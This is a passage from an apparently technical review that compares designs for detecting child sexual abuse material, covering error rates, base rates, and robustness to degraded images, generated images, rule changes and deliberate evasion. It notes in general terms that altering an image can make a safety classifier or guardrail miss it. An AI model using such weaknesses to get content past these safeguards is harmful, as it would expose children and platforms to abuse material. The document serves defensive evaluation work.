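The nudity model alone came within 1.4 points of the best combination because the RCPD collection has almost three times as much CSAM as adult pornography. A perfect nudity detector that did not account for age would have a balanced accuracy of 89% on it. The researchers acknowledge that this imbalance may favour nudity detection. On a service with a lot of adult pornography, such a detector would be useless because it would flag that material too.

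The poor result for age is more surprising, because a perfect age part would have scored about 85% by itself, and the same age model had been useful in the fixed rule. The difference may be that the fixed rule used the model's age estimate directly, while XGBoost had to be trained to recover age from 256 numbers, using fewer than 2,000 images. With the uncompressed vectors, the score was 59.4%. A builder using this design should include the estimated age itself among the inputs.

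SHAP, which estimates how much each input affected a model's predictions, gave similar results. In cross-validation, nudity had an average importance of 0.61, places 0.22 with the better of the two models, and age and gender 0.12.

A police expert also examined maps that placed images with similar vectors close together. The nudity model put young girls in swimwear near adult pornography, but boys in swimwear further away. A detector built on it may therefore raise more false alarms on innocent pictures of girls than of boys. The expert also found a cluster of mostly CSAM in which faces were absent or hard to detect. XGBoost could have learned to treat a missing face as a sign of abuse. That may work in this collection, but it would cause false alarms on lawful pictures with the faces cropped out.

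### Training on real material throughout

The best-documented example of the third design covers only the conduct part. Gutfeter and colleagues trained one version on the Polish hotline's images and another only on lawful images. They tested both versions on the hotline's images and on a public collection of adult pornography.

| Training images | Accuracy on hotline images | Accuracy on adult pornography collection |
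|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| Adult pornography and ordinary photographs | 71.0% | 79.4% |

Each version did better on images from its own source. Part of the 19-point gap on the hotline's images therefore comes from testing the hotline's classifier on images from the same source as its training data, and it might lose that advantage on another hotline's images. But the version trained on lawful data led by only five points on images from its own source, so training on real images does seem to have been more useful. The paper gives an F1 score for the first of these four results and only accuracy for the other three. It doesn't report overall precision or recall for any of them.

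A classifier trained on real examples of abuse still needs ordinary photographs in its training data. The first version of the hotline's classifier wrongly flagged pictures of people eating, close-ups of hands, and scenes with a bed. The researchers noticed this only because they also tested it on public photographs, which they were allowed to look at. Adding public photographs to the training data cut the false positive rate on such photographs from 1.6% to 0.8%.

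German prosecutors have seen similar errors. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* reports that research classifiers at ZAC NRW, a state cybercrime unit, had false positive rates of 5% to 7% on seized material and even flagged flowers. The prosecutors had tuned them to miss as little as possible, which is reasonable when a suspect's devices are already in custody. A platform that scans everyone's uploads would need a much lower false positive rate.

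### Results without a shared test

Other published figures are higher, but they come from tests that aren't comparable. In one early project, researchers combined separate models for age and nudity, and a local police force tested the resulting system on its own case files. In these preliminary tests, it classified videos with up to 97% accuracy, though "up to" suggests that 97% was the best of several results.

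Gangwar and colleagues (2021) combined a child detector and a pornography detector in a system called AttM-CNN. Ernesto and colleagues list its accuracy as 92.7%, and 93.1% for a classifier that Oronowicz-Jaśkowiak and colleagues trained on expert-reviewed CSAM. Each team used its own collection, so the 0.4-point difference doesn't show which design is better.

Despite its title, *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2020) used no abuse material. It tested OpenNSFW for a European police tool on 3,000 pornographic and 3,000 other images from a public collection. Precision was 78% and recall 74%. The reported recall always equals the accuracy, which suggests that the precision and recall figures are averages over the two classes. If so, they don't show how much of the pornography the classifier found.

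Morais, Fidalgo and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent fixed-rule detector in *Cribado de CSAM basado en visión artificial*. It flags an image if any face looks under 20 and a pornography classifier scores the image above 0.6. The researchers had no access to CSAM, so they could not measure recall, and every flag in their tests was a false alarm.

| Collection | Images | False alarms | False positive rate |
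|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Faces-30K | 30,817 | 4 | 0.01% |
| Juvenile-80K | 59,539 | 4 | 0.007% |
| SexualActs-150K | 150,646 | 452 | 0.30% |
| APD-2M | 2,220,330 | 2,103 | 0.09% |

These rates are very low, but a detector that flagged nothing would have even lower ones. This detector never flags an image in which it finds no face, so in RCPD it would miss many of the 172 CSAM images without a visible child's face. The pornography classifier was also trained on 20,000 images from APD-2M, the largest of the test collections, so the test images there were similar to its training data.

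The researchers also made two collections, of about 81,000 and 17,000 images, for training better conduct parts. Both have three classes, which are pornography, easy ordinary images, and difficult ordinary images such as beach scenes. On the larger collection, a new classifier had a precision of 81% and a recall of 78%, averaged over the classes. A similar classifier had scored above 99% on a two-class subset of the same source. The extra class makes the task harder but also exposes the errors that matter most for a composed detector. However, software assigned most of the labels, and the researchers dropped images it labeled with low confidence, so the truly ambiguous cases are probably missing.

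### What operators publish

Organisations that run example-trained classifiers publish much less than researchers do. Thorn, an American non-profit, sells a detection service called Safer, whose classifier was trained on confirmed abuse material, some of it from reports to NCMEC. According to Thorn's *Safer impact report 2026* (2026), Safer detected more than 3.84 million files of potential new CSAM in 2025. This figure counts flagged files, so it doesn't show how many flags were correct or how many abuse images the classifier missed.

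Thorn's *Expert-backed solutions for CSE text and CSAM detection* explains that customers choose the level of precision. A figure like the one in the headline *New AI tool detects child sexual abuse material with '99% precision'* is therefore hard to interpret without the recall at the same setting. In Ars Technica's *Child safety org launches AI model trained on real child sex abuse* (2024), the chief executive of Thorn's partner Hive declined to give accuracy statistics, but said platforms would have no interest in a tool that was wrong 99 times out of 100, which is a very low bar.

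*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) illustrates how much recall an operator may have to give up for precision. It discusses a system for finding abusive accounts that had 50% recall at 95% precision. The paper argues that a large platform would find even that precision too low for child abuse cases, and would accept lower recall to aim for about 99%. This is how the paper expects platforms to behave, and no operator has published figures to confirm it.

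Google told the European Commission that it uses classifiers to find new CSAM, but the error ratio it submitted covers only hash matching. None of the companies gave a separate ratio for each technology, and Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate one. The Commission concludes that human reviewers overwhelmingly confirm what the software flags, but for most of these companies, that finding reflects the accuracy of hash matching more than that of classifiers.

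Yubo's error ratio of 13% for 2024 is an apparent exception because it is reported for new CSAM and grooming, but it may describe only grooming in text. The same report says that Yubo's detection of grooming in text was 87% accurate, meaning that moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flagged cases, which leaves exactly 13% in error. If the ratio does describe only text, the report contains no error figure for any image classifier.

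The Commission also mentions a tool that Discord built on CLIP and released for others to use. The Commission describes the results as "positive" but gives no numbers.

Better figures may still become available. According to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026), the temporary rules that allow this scanning will continue, including the companies' reporting duties. A standard reporting form has existed since November 2024, but none of the companies used it for their 2024 figures.

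By 1 December 2026, 594 researchers had signed an open letter warning that technologies for detecting CSAM and grooming can't be relied on, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). Without published error rates, it is hard to test that warning or dismiss it.

Precision also doesn't count every kind of mistake. Internet Policy Review reports that in 2024, prosecutors at ZAC NRW declined to open about 2,300 investigations because hijackers had used the suspects' accounts to post abuse material. The software had correctly recognised the images, but the account holders had done nothing wrong.

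### Why the figures can't be ranked

The next table puts the main results side by side.

| Detector | Test images | Share of positives | Other images | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, 2019 | 2,138 from police | 39% | Adult pornography, other pictures of children and adults, scenes without people | 63.6% | 80.7% |
| Small model trained in custody, 2026 | About 428 of the same images | 36% | The same mix | 84.0% | 82.9% |
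| Conduct part trained on real material, 2024 | 7,688 from a hotline | 64% | Neutral images, nearly half with nudity or mild erotica | Not given | Not given |
| Fixed rule, 2026 | 2.5 million lawful images | 0% | Faces, young people, adult pornography and ordinary images | Not measured | Not measurable |

Only the first two rows share a source. The third is for a different task, detecting explicit images regardless of age.

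None of these precision figures would hold on a platform, where the base rate is far lower. The small model wrongly flagged about 10% of permitted images. If one image in a thousand were CSAM, its precision would fall from 83% to about 0.8%. For half its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to be below about one in 1,200. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 3,600 permitted images with no false positives, but the held-out test had only about 272.

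Accuracy is even less informative when CSAM is rare. At one image in a thousand, a detector that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate.

The false positive rate also depends on which permitted images a tester chooses. The perfect nudity detector that ignores age, for example, would have a false positive rate of 22% on RCPD, nearly zero on landscapes, and nearly 100% on an adult website. Adjusting for the base rate doesn't correct for this, so an operator needs to measure false alarms on images from its own service.

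### What a fair trial would hold constant

A fair comparison would apply one written definition of the forbidden class, including the age limit, to all three designs and give them the same encoder and lawful training images. The fixed rule would use nothing more. The small model would also learn from a set of real abuse images, and the third classifier could use that same set to adjust the whole encoder. Any difference in the results would then come from whether and how each design used the real images.

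The test images should be new to every detector, and no child should appear in both the training and test images. Some test images should come from the source that supplied the training images and some from a different hotline or country, to show whether any detector does better on images from the source it was trained on. The permitted images should include pornography of young-looking adults, innocent family and medical pictures, and ordinary uploads.

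Each team should set its thresholds in advance so that all the detectors have the same false positive rate on a separate set of lawful images. The authorised body can then compare their recall directly, and count the images that one detector finds and another misses. Suppose 10% of all the abuse images are found only by the first detector and 5% only by the second. A trial would need about 470 independent abuse images to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. RCPD has enough images for this, although fewer of them are independent if many belong to the same series.

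A hotline can estimate a classifier's error rates on unseen material by training it on images confirmed before a certain date and testing it on images confirmed later, which were new at the time. The claim in Internet Policy Review that nobody can establish such rates beforehand, because there are no correct labels to test against, is therefore too strong. It is still partly right, because the test measures how well the detector handles last year's new material, and next year's may be different.

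### What each design costs

The fixed rule needs abuse images only for its final test, so a company without a police or hotline partner can build it lawfully. The small model needs a partner who can label images, extract the vectors and run the training. Ernesto and colleagues used only 0.274 kilowatt-hours of electricity for all their experiments, so an ordinary police computer could probably do this work. Training a classifier throughout on real material requires long-term custody of a larger collection, with more powerful hardware in the same secure place.

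The risk of leaking training data follows a similar order. Ernesto and colleagues say that no one should publish a model trained directly on abuse images, because an attacker may be able to recover training data from it. A small combining model contains less of this data, but its inputs are detailed summaries of real abuse images, so they restricted access to it too. That limits the benefit of sharing the other parts, because another police force would still need either the restricted model or its own images to train a replacement.

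The fixed rule has nothing of this kind to leak, provided its encoder never saw abuse material. But as with the other designs, an offender could use a published detector to search for abuse images. A builder should consider this risk before releasing a complete composed detector, even if every part is already public.

Updates are also easiest with a fixed rule. The builder can replace the age model, measure the new one on lawful images, and ask the partner to repeat only the final test. In the second design, a new age model produces different vectors, so the partner has to process the abuse images again and retrain the small model. In the third, the custodian has to retrain the whole classifier. Both retrained classifiers then need another test.

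A fixed rule gives the clearest explanation of a flag, because a reviewer can see which face looked under 18 and how high the explicitness score was. The small model can show only how much each part influenced the decision, though this did reveal how heavily the model relied on nudity. A classifier trained throughout on real material usually gives just a score, unless the operator also runs a body-region detector.

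For a builder with a lawful partner, the second design is probably the best to try after a fixed rule. It requires little computing and can learn from hundreds of abuse images. But the partner should first add much more adult pornography to the training and test sets, or the small model may learn to detect nudity and largely ignore age.

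## Robustness to altered images, new sources and changed rules

A detector that passes its tests may still fail on newer images or after the rules change. The term "robustness" covers resistance to failures caused by four different kinds of change.

| Change | Example | Does the correct decision change? |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation | A photograph is dark, noisy or heavily compressed | No |
| New source | The images are drawings or come from an image generator | Sometimes, because the law may treat them differently |
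| Changed rule | A service bans something it used to allow | Yes, for some images |
| Deliberate evasion | Someone alters an image so that the detector will miss it | No |

A detector can handle altered images well but new sources or changed rules badly, so an assessor should ask which of the three a claim of robustness covers.

### Dark, noisy and compressed images

Image degradation should hurt a composed detector more than a classifier trained on examples, because both of the detector's parts have to work on the same degraded image. The parts are also usually trained on public photographs, while the police or hotline material used to train a classifier probably includes many degraded images. But the loss may be limited if both parts fail on the same images.

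No one seems to have tested both designs on the same degraded images. The nearest evidence comes from privacy classification. In *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification*, Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025) asked three vision-language models whether photographs were likely to contain private information. Privacy is only a stand-in for safety, since it depends heavily on context and personal preference, and a private photograph need not show a child or anything explicit.

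The researchers used two public collections, PrivacyAlert and IPD, and compared the models with S2P, a small model trained to recognise private images. The table gives balanced accuracy on the unaltered images.

| Model | Parameters | PrivacyAlert | IPD | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2P | 24 million | 75.4% | 80.5% | 0.009 |
| LLaVA | 13 billion | 73.4% | 71.3% | 0.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4.2 billion | 66.8% | 62.6% | 2.0 |
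| MiniCPM | 8.5 billion | 67.7% | 57.9% | 4.6 |

S2P was the most accurate on both collections. The researchers describe it as about a hundred times faster, and the measured speedups range from 57 to 526 times. The models ran on different graphics processors, but S2P had the weakest one, so the hardware didn't give it an advantage.

S2P does slightly better than LLaVA on PrivacyAlert, but the two make very different kinds of errors. LLaVA found 89% of the private images and wrongly flagged 43% of the public ones, while S2P found 63% and wrongly flagged 12%. An operator who mainly wants to avoid missing private images might prefer LLaVA, at least at these settings.

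Baia and colleagues then compressed the PrivacyAlert images, changed their brightness and added two kinds of random noise, and retested LLaVA, Phi-3.5-Vision and S2P on them. All three performed well on compressed images, and LLaVA was the most stable overall. S2P became less accurate on very dark or very noisy images. The researchers suggest that training it on altered copies could help. This remedy is also inexpensive and lawful for both parts of a composed detector.

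When LLaVA changed a correct answer, it mostly switched from "public" to "private". The equivalent in a safety detector would be more false alarms rather than more misses. In a detector that requires two concepts together, these increases can multiply. If noise doubles the false positive rate for each concept and the errors are independent, the detector flags four times as many images that contain neither concept.

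Phi-3.5-Vision's results look more stable than they were because the researchers counted every unclear answer as "private". The model gave no clear yes or no for 7% of the original images and 33% of those with the heaviest noise. If a composed detector counted unclear answers as "no", one would be enough to make it miss a forbidden image. A builder should choose a rule for unclear answers before testing and report how many there were.

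LLaVA was much less stable when the researchers changed the question by telling it to imagine that it had taken the photographs and was about to upload them to a social network. Its recall fell from 89% to 52% on PrivacyAlert and from 70% to 10% on IPD.

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested safety classifiers directly in *UnsafeBench* by adding weak random noise to images that the classifiers had judged correctly. Each of the seven classifiers still judged about 95% or more of these images correctly. The seven included NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion filter, so neither small classifiers nor CLIP-based ones seem especially sensitive to mild noise.

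### Generated images and drawings

A new source can change both how images look and which law applies to them. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) separates "authentic" images, recorded with a camera, from realistic and photorealistic ones, which are generated or altered but still look like genuine scenes.

The law in England and Wales treats photorealistic generated images like photographs, but Mai and colleagues explain that cartoons and other non-realistic images fall under a separate offence with a different threshold for the content. A builder who adds drawings to a detector may therefore need a second definition of the conduct part.

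US federal law raises a harder problem, because the legality of a wholly synthetic image can depend on whether it is obscene. The test is whether the average person, applying community standards, would think the material appeals to a "prurient interest", whether it is patently offensive, and whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues point out that this judgement depends on context and can't be made from the image alone. A conjunction of age and explicitness can find images that need this judgement, but a person has to make it.

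It is hard to predict which design would lose more accuracy on a new source. Both parts of a composed detector might misclassify a generated picture, and an example-trained classifier may have learned mostly from photographs. The composed detector is easier to repair, because its builder can add generated pictures from the open cells to each part's training data, while only an authorised body can collect the new abuse images needed to update an example-trained classifier.

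Qu and colleagues used about 10,000 images to measure the effect of a new source. The real images came from LAION-5B and the generated ones from Lexica, an online gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. The table shows F1 scores for sexual content.

| Classifier | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| NSFW_Detector | 78.3 | 67.8 |
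| NudeNet | 65.0 | 59.6 |
| MultiHeaded | 69.2 | 81.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| LLaVA | 67.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4V | 86.6 | 82.7 |

NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained on real images and did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained on generated images and did worse on real ones. Each version of the Polish hotline's classifiers also did better on images from the source it was trained on. Small differences in the table mean little, because F1 also depends on the share of unsafe images in each group.

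Generators have improved greatly since 2024, so classifiers may now have less trouble with their most realistic pictures, though probably still struggle with drawings. Qu and colleagues examined the classifiers' mistakes and found that many of the generated images had an artistic style or an unusual layout. A small controlled test, based on 17 real images, supported the idea that style and layout contributed to the mistakes. Classifiers trained on real images generally detected less as the style or layout became less like an ordinary photograph's.

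Training on both sources seems to help. After Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA on their mixed collection, it had an F1 of 67.5 on a separate set of 800 generated images, compared with 57.7 for GPT-4V. This is still a modest score. Even an ordinary new source can cause poor performance. Probes trained on one harmless benchmark had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.67 on another.

These tests concern the conduct part. The age part may do worse on drawings, because an estimator trained on photographs of faces has little basis for judging a cartoon character's age.

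### When the rule changes

A changed rule should hurt an example-trained classifier most, because the classifier learned the old rule from its labels. In a composed detector that combines its parts with ordinary code, the rule is in the code, separate from the parts. If a country raises its legal age limit from 16 to 18, the builder can change one threshold and test the age part again. But if the new rule depends on a concept that no part recognises, such as whether an image is a drawing, the builder has to add and test a new part.

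In March 2026, Piao and colleagues published SafeEditBench, which tests whether a model adjusts its decisions when the policy changes. They used an image editor to turn unsafe images into safe ones with as few changes as possible, which produced 62 pairs. Human annotators then labelled every image under five policies. The most permissive, L1, allows everything in the test, while L5 bans even a kiss. L3 and L4 are close to common social standards.

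The researchers trained each copy of a vision-language model on one policy and tested it on all five. Some copies learned to reproduce the correct answers through supervised training, and others learned by reinforcement learning. Scores are F1, except for L1, which is scored by accuracy because it has no unsafe images.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
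| Supervised, on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement, on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised, on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement, on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Supervised training on L1 produced a model that classified everything as safe, but this failure is artificial because every L1 training label was "safe". The paper also reports severe losses after training on L5, but the score fell by only seven points on L1 and one point on L2, and the average of the five scores rose slightly.

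QwenGuard-7B, a guardrail (a model trained to screen content), provides better evidence of overfitting. Its guardrail training lowered its overall SafeEditBench score by 16 points and also made it worse at ordinary tasks. It averaged 36.0 on four general tests of image understanding, compared with 56.9 for the same model before this training. When the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about the number of oncoming cars, it returned a safety assessment of the street. A composed detector needs parts that answer the question asked, so a builder should be wary of using such a guardrail as a part.

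Piao and colleagues propose a different training method, SafeGuard-VL. The model first learns to describe the harmful elements in about 100,000 images, without classifying them, and is then trained by reinforcement learning under stated policies. On UnsafeBench, the full method raised F1 from 41.7 to 72.2. On SafeEditBench, a version trained only by reinforcement learning reached 49.4 after the researchers added edited pairs to its training data. This version mostly avoided the damage that ordinary training had done, and scored much higher than QwenGuard-7B. But it scored only 0.7 points above the untrained model, a gain too small to mean much on 62 pairs.

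Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEVISION*, trained a guardrail on safe images and nine categories of harmful ones. They wrote six different questions and answers for each image so that the model would learn to do more than classify. A user can later add a category without new images by putting its definition and a few written examples in the prompt.

The researchers tested SafeVision on eight additional categories, including gambling, bullying and cults. The larger version did about as well as GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-26B, two general models, and much better than two other specialised guardrails. The smaller version tended to fall back on the categories it had been trained on. However, some of the new categories, such as guns and cocaine, overlapped with the training data, which already had a category for weapons and substance abuse.

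SafeVision shows that a classifier trained on harmful examples can adapt to some new rules. A developer could lawfully write a definition of CSAM for such a model, but the model would have to recognise a combination it was not trained on, as a composed detector does.

Newer guardrails have made clearer progress. For *PolicyShiftGuard*, released in July 2026, Song and colleagues tested the same images under policies that required opposite decisions. Their policy shift score counts a pair of decisions as correct only if the model blocks the image under the policy that forbids it and passes it under the policy that allows it.

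| Model | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The first two models have respectable F1 scores but almost never changed their decisions correctly when the policy changed. PolicyShiftGuard trained on pairs in which one policy allowed an image and another banned it. Its F1 fell to 59.2 when the researchers removed the part of the training that compared the two cases in each pair. It also scored 61.7 on SafeEditBench, compared with 49.4 for SafeGuard-VL. But on policies left out of PolicyShiftGuard's training, Gemini 3 Flash made the correct decision 78.3% of the time, compared with 69.9% for PolicyShiftGuard.

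A composed detector would have an unfair advantage on this benchmark because Song and colleagues produced the labels by applying coded rules to each image's attributes. A detector that recognised those attributes correctly and used the same code would get every pair right. This is a good argument for keeping the rule in code, but a fair comparison of designs would need labels from people who judged each image directly.

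New bans seem harder for models to follow than new permissions. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, presents a guardrail that checks content against each rule in its prompt. The researchers compared it with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, on 2,000 examples.

| Effect of the new policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content stays unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe content stays safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
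| Unsafe content becomes safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe content becomes unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |

SingGuard was much better at applying new bans, but its slow mode, which reasons through the rules before answering, still missed 43% of the content those bans covered and took 7.3 seconds per example. Its fast mode missed 46% and took 0.4 seconds. In a composed detector, the code would apply a new ban whenever the parts recognised the banned concepts, so any misses would come from the parts failing to recognise them.

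### Deliberate evasion

Composed detectors have a serious weakness, because a conjunction fails when any part misses its concept, so an evader has to defeat only one part. Detectors that compare a single vector for the whole image with captions, as the Stable Diffusion filter does, have another weakness, because unrelated content in the image can reduce the similarity.

Example-trained classifiers are vulnerable too. Qu and colleagues found that deliberate alterations caused far more errors than random noise in all seven classifiers they tested. The least resistant was a nudity detector that its developers had trained from scratch on labelled examples. The researchers had full access to the classifiers, so the results are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user could do. Training on examples may not be the cause, because a LLaVA model became much more resistant after the researchers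 trained it on their own labelled images.

### When a second layer helps

A service can run several detectors and flag an image if any of them responds. This can make up for one detector's weaknesses, but only if the others fail on different images.

Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of forbidden images. The share that both miss is 20% times the chance that the second misses an image the first missed. If their failures are independent, that chance is also 20%, so both miss 4% of the images.

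| Overlap between the misses | Missed by both | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 96% |
| Half of each detector's misses are shared | 10 | 90% |
| All misses are shared | 20 | 80% |

In the last row, the second detector finds nothing new and may still add false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of permitted images, together they could flag up to 2%. Within a composed detector, however, it helps if the components miss the same images.

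Detectors with different names may share the same blind spots. Four of the five smaller classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested were built on CLIP, and so was LLaVA. The researchers also found 58 hateful images that both GPT-4V and Q16, a CLIP-based classifier, had missed. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and GPT-4V missed 14.4%, so if their errors were independent, about 4.4% of the images would get past both. If 58 images were 4.4% of the total, the collection would contain about 1,300 hateful images, nearly a third of its unsafe images across 11 categories. It probably contains fewer, which would mean that the two models missed the same images more often than chance would predict.

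Hash matching is useful alongside a composed detector because it can recognise a known image even if the age part misjudges the person's age. For new images, an example-trained classifier built on a different encoder would probably add more than a second composed detector with the same age model. An authorised body can check this by counting the forbidden images that both detectors miss. That count applies only to the kind of images tested, and someone trying to evade detection may be able to make both detectors fail on the same image.
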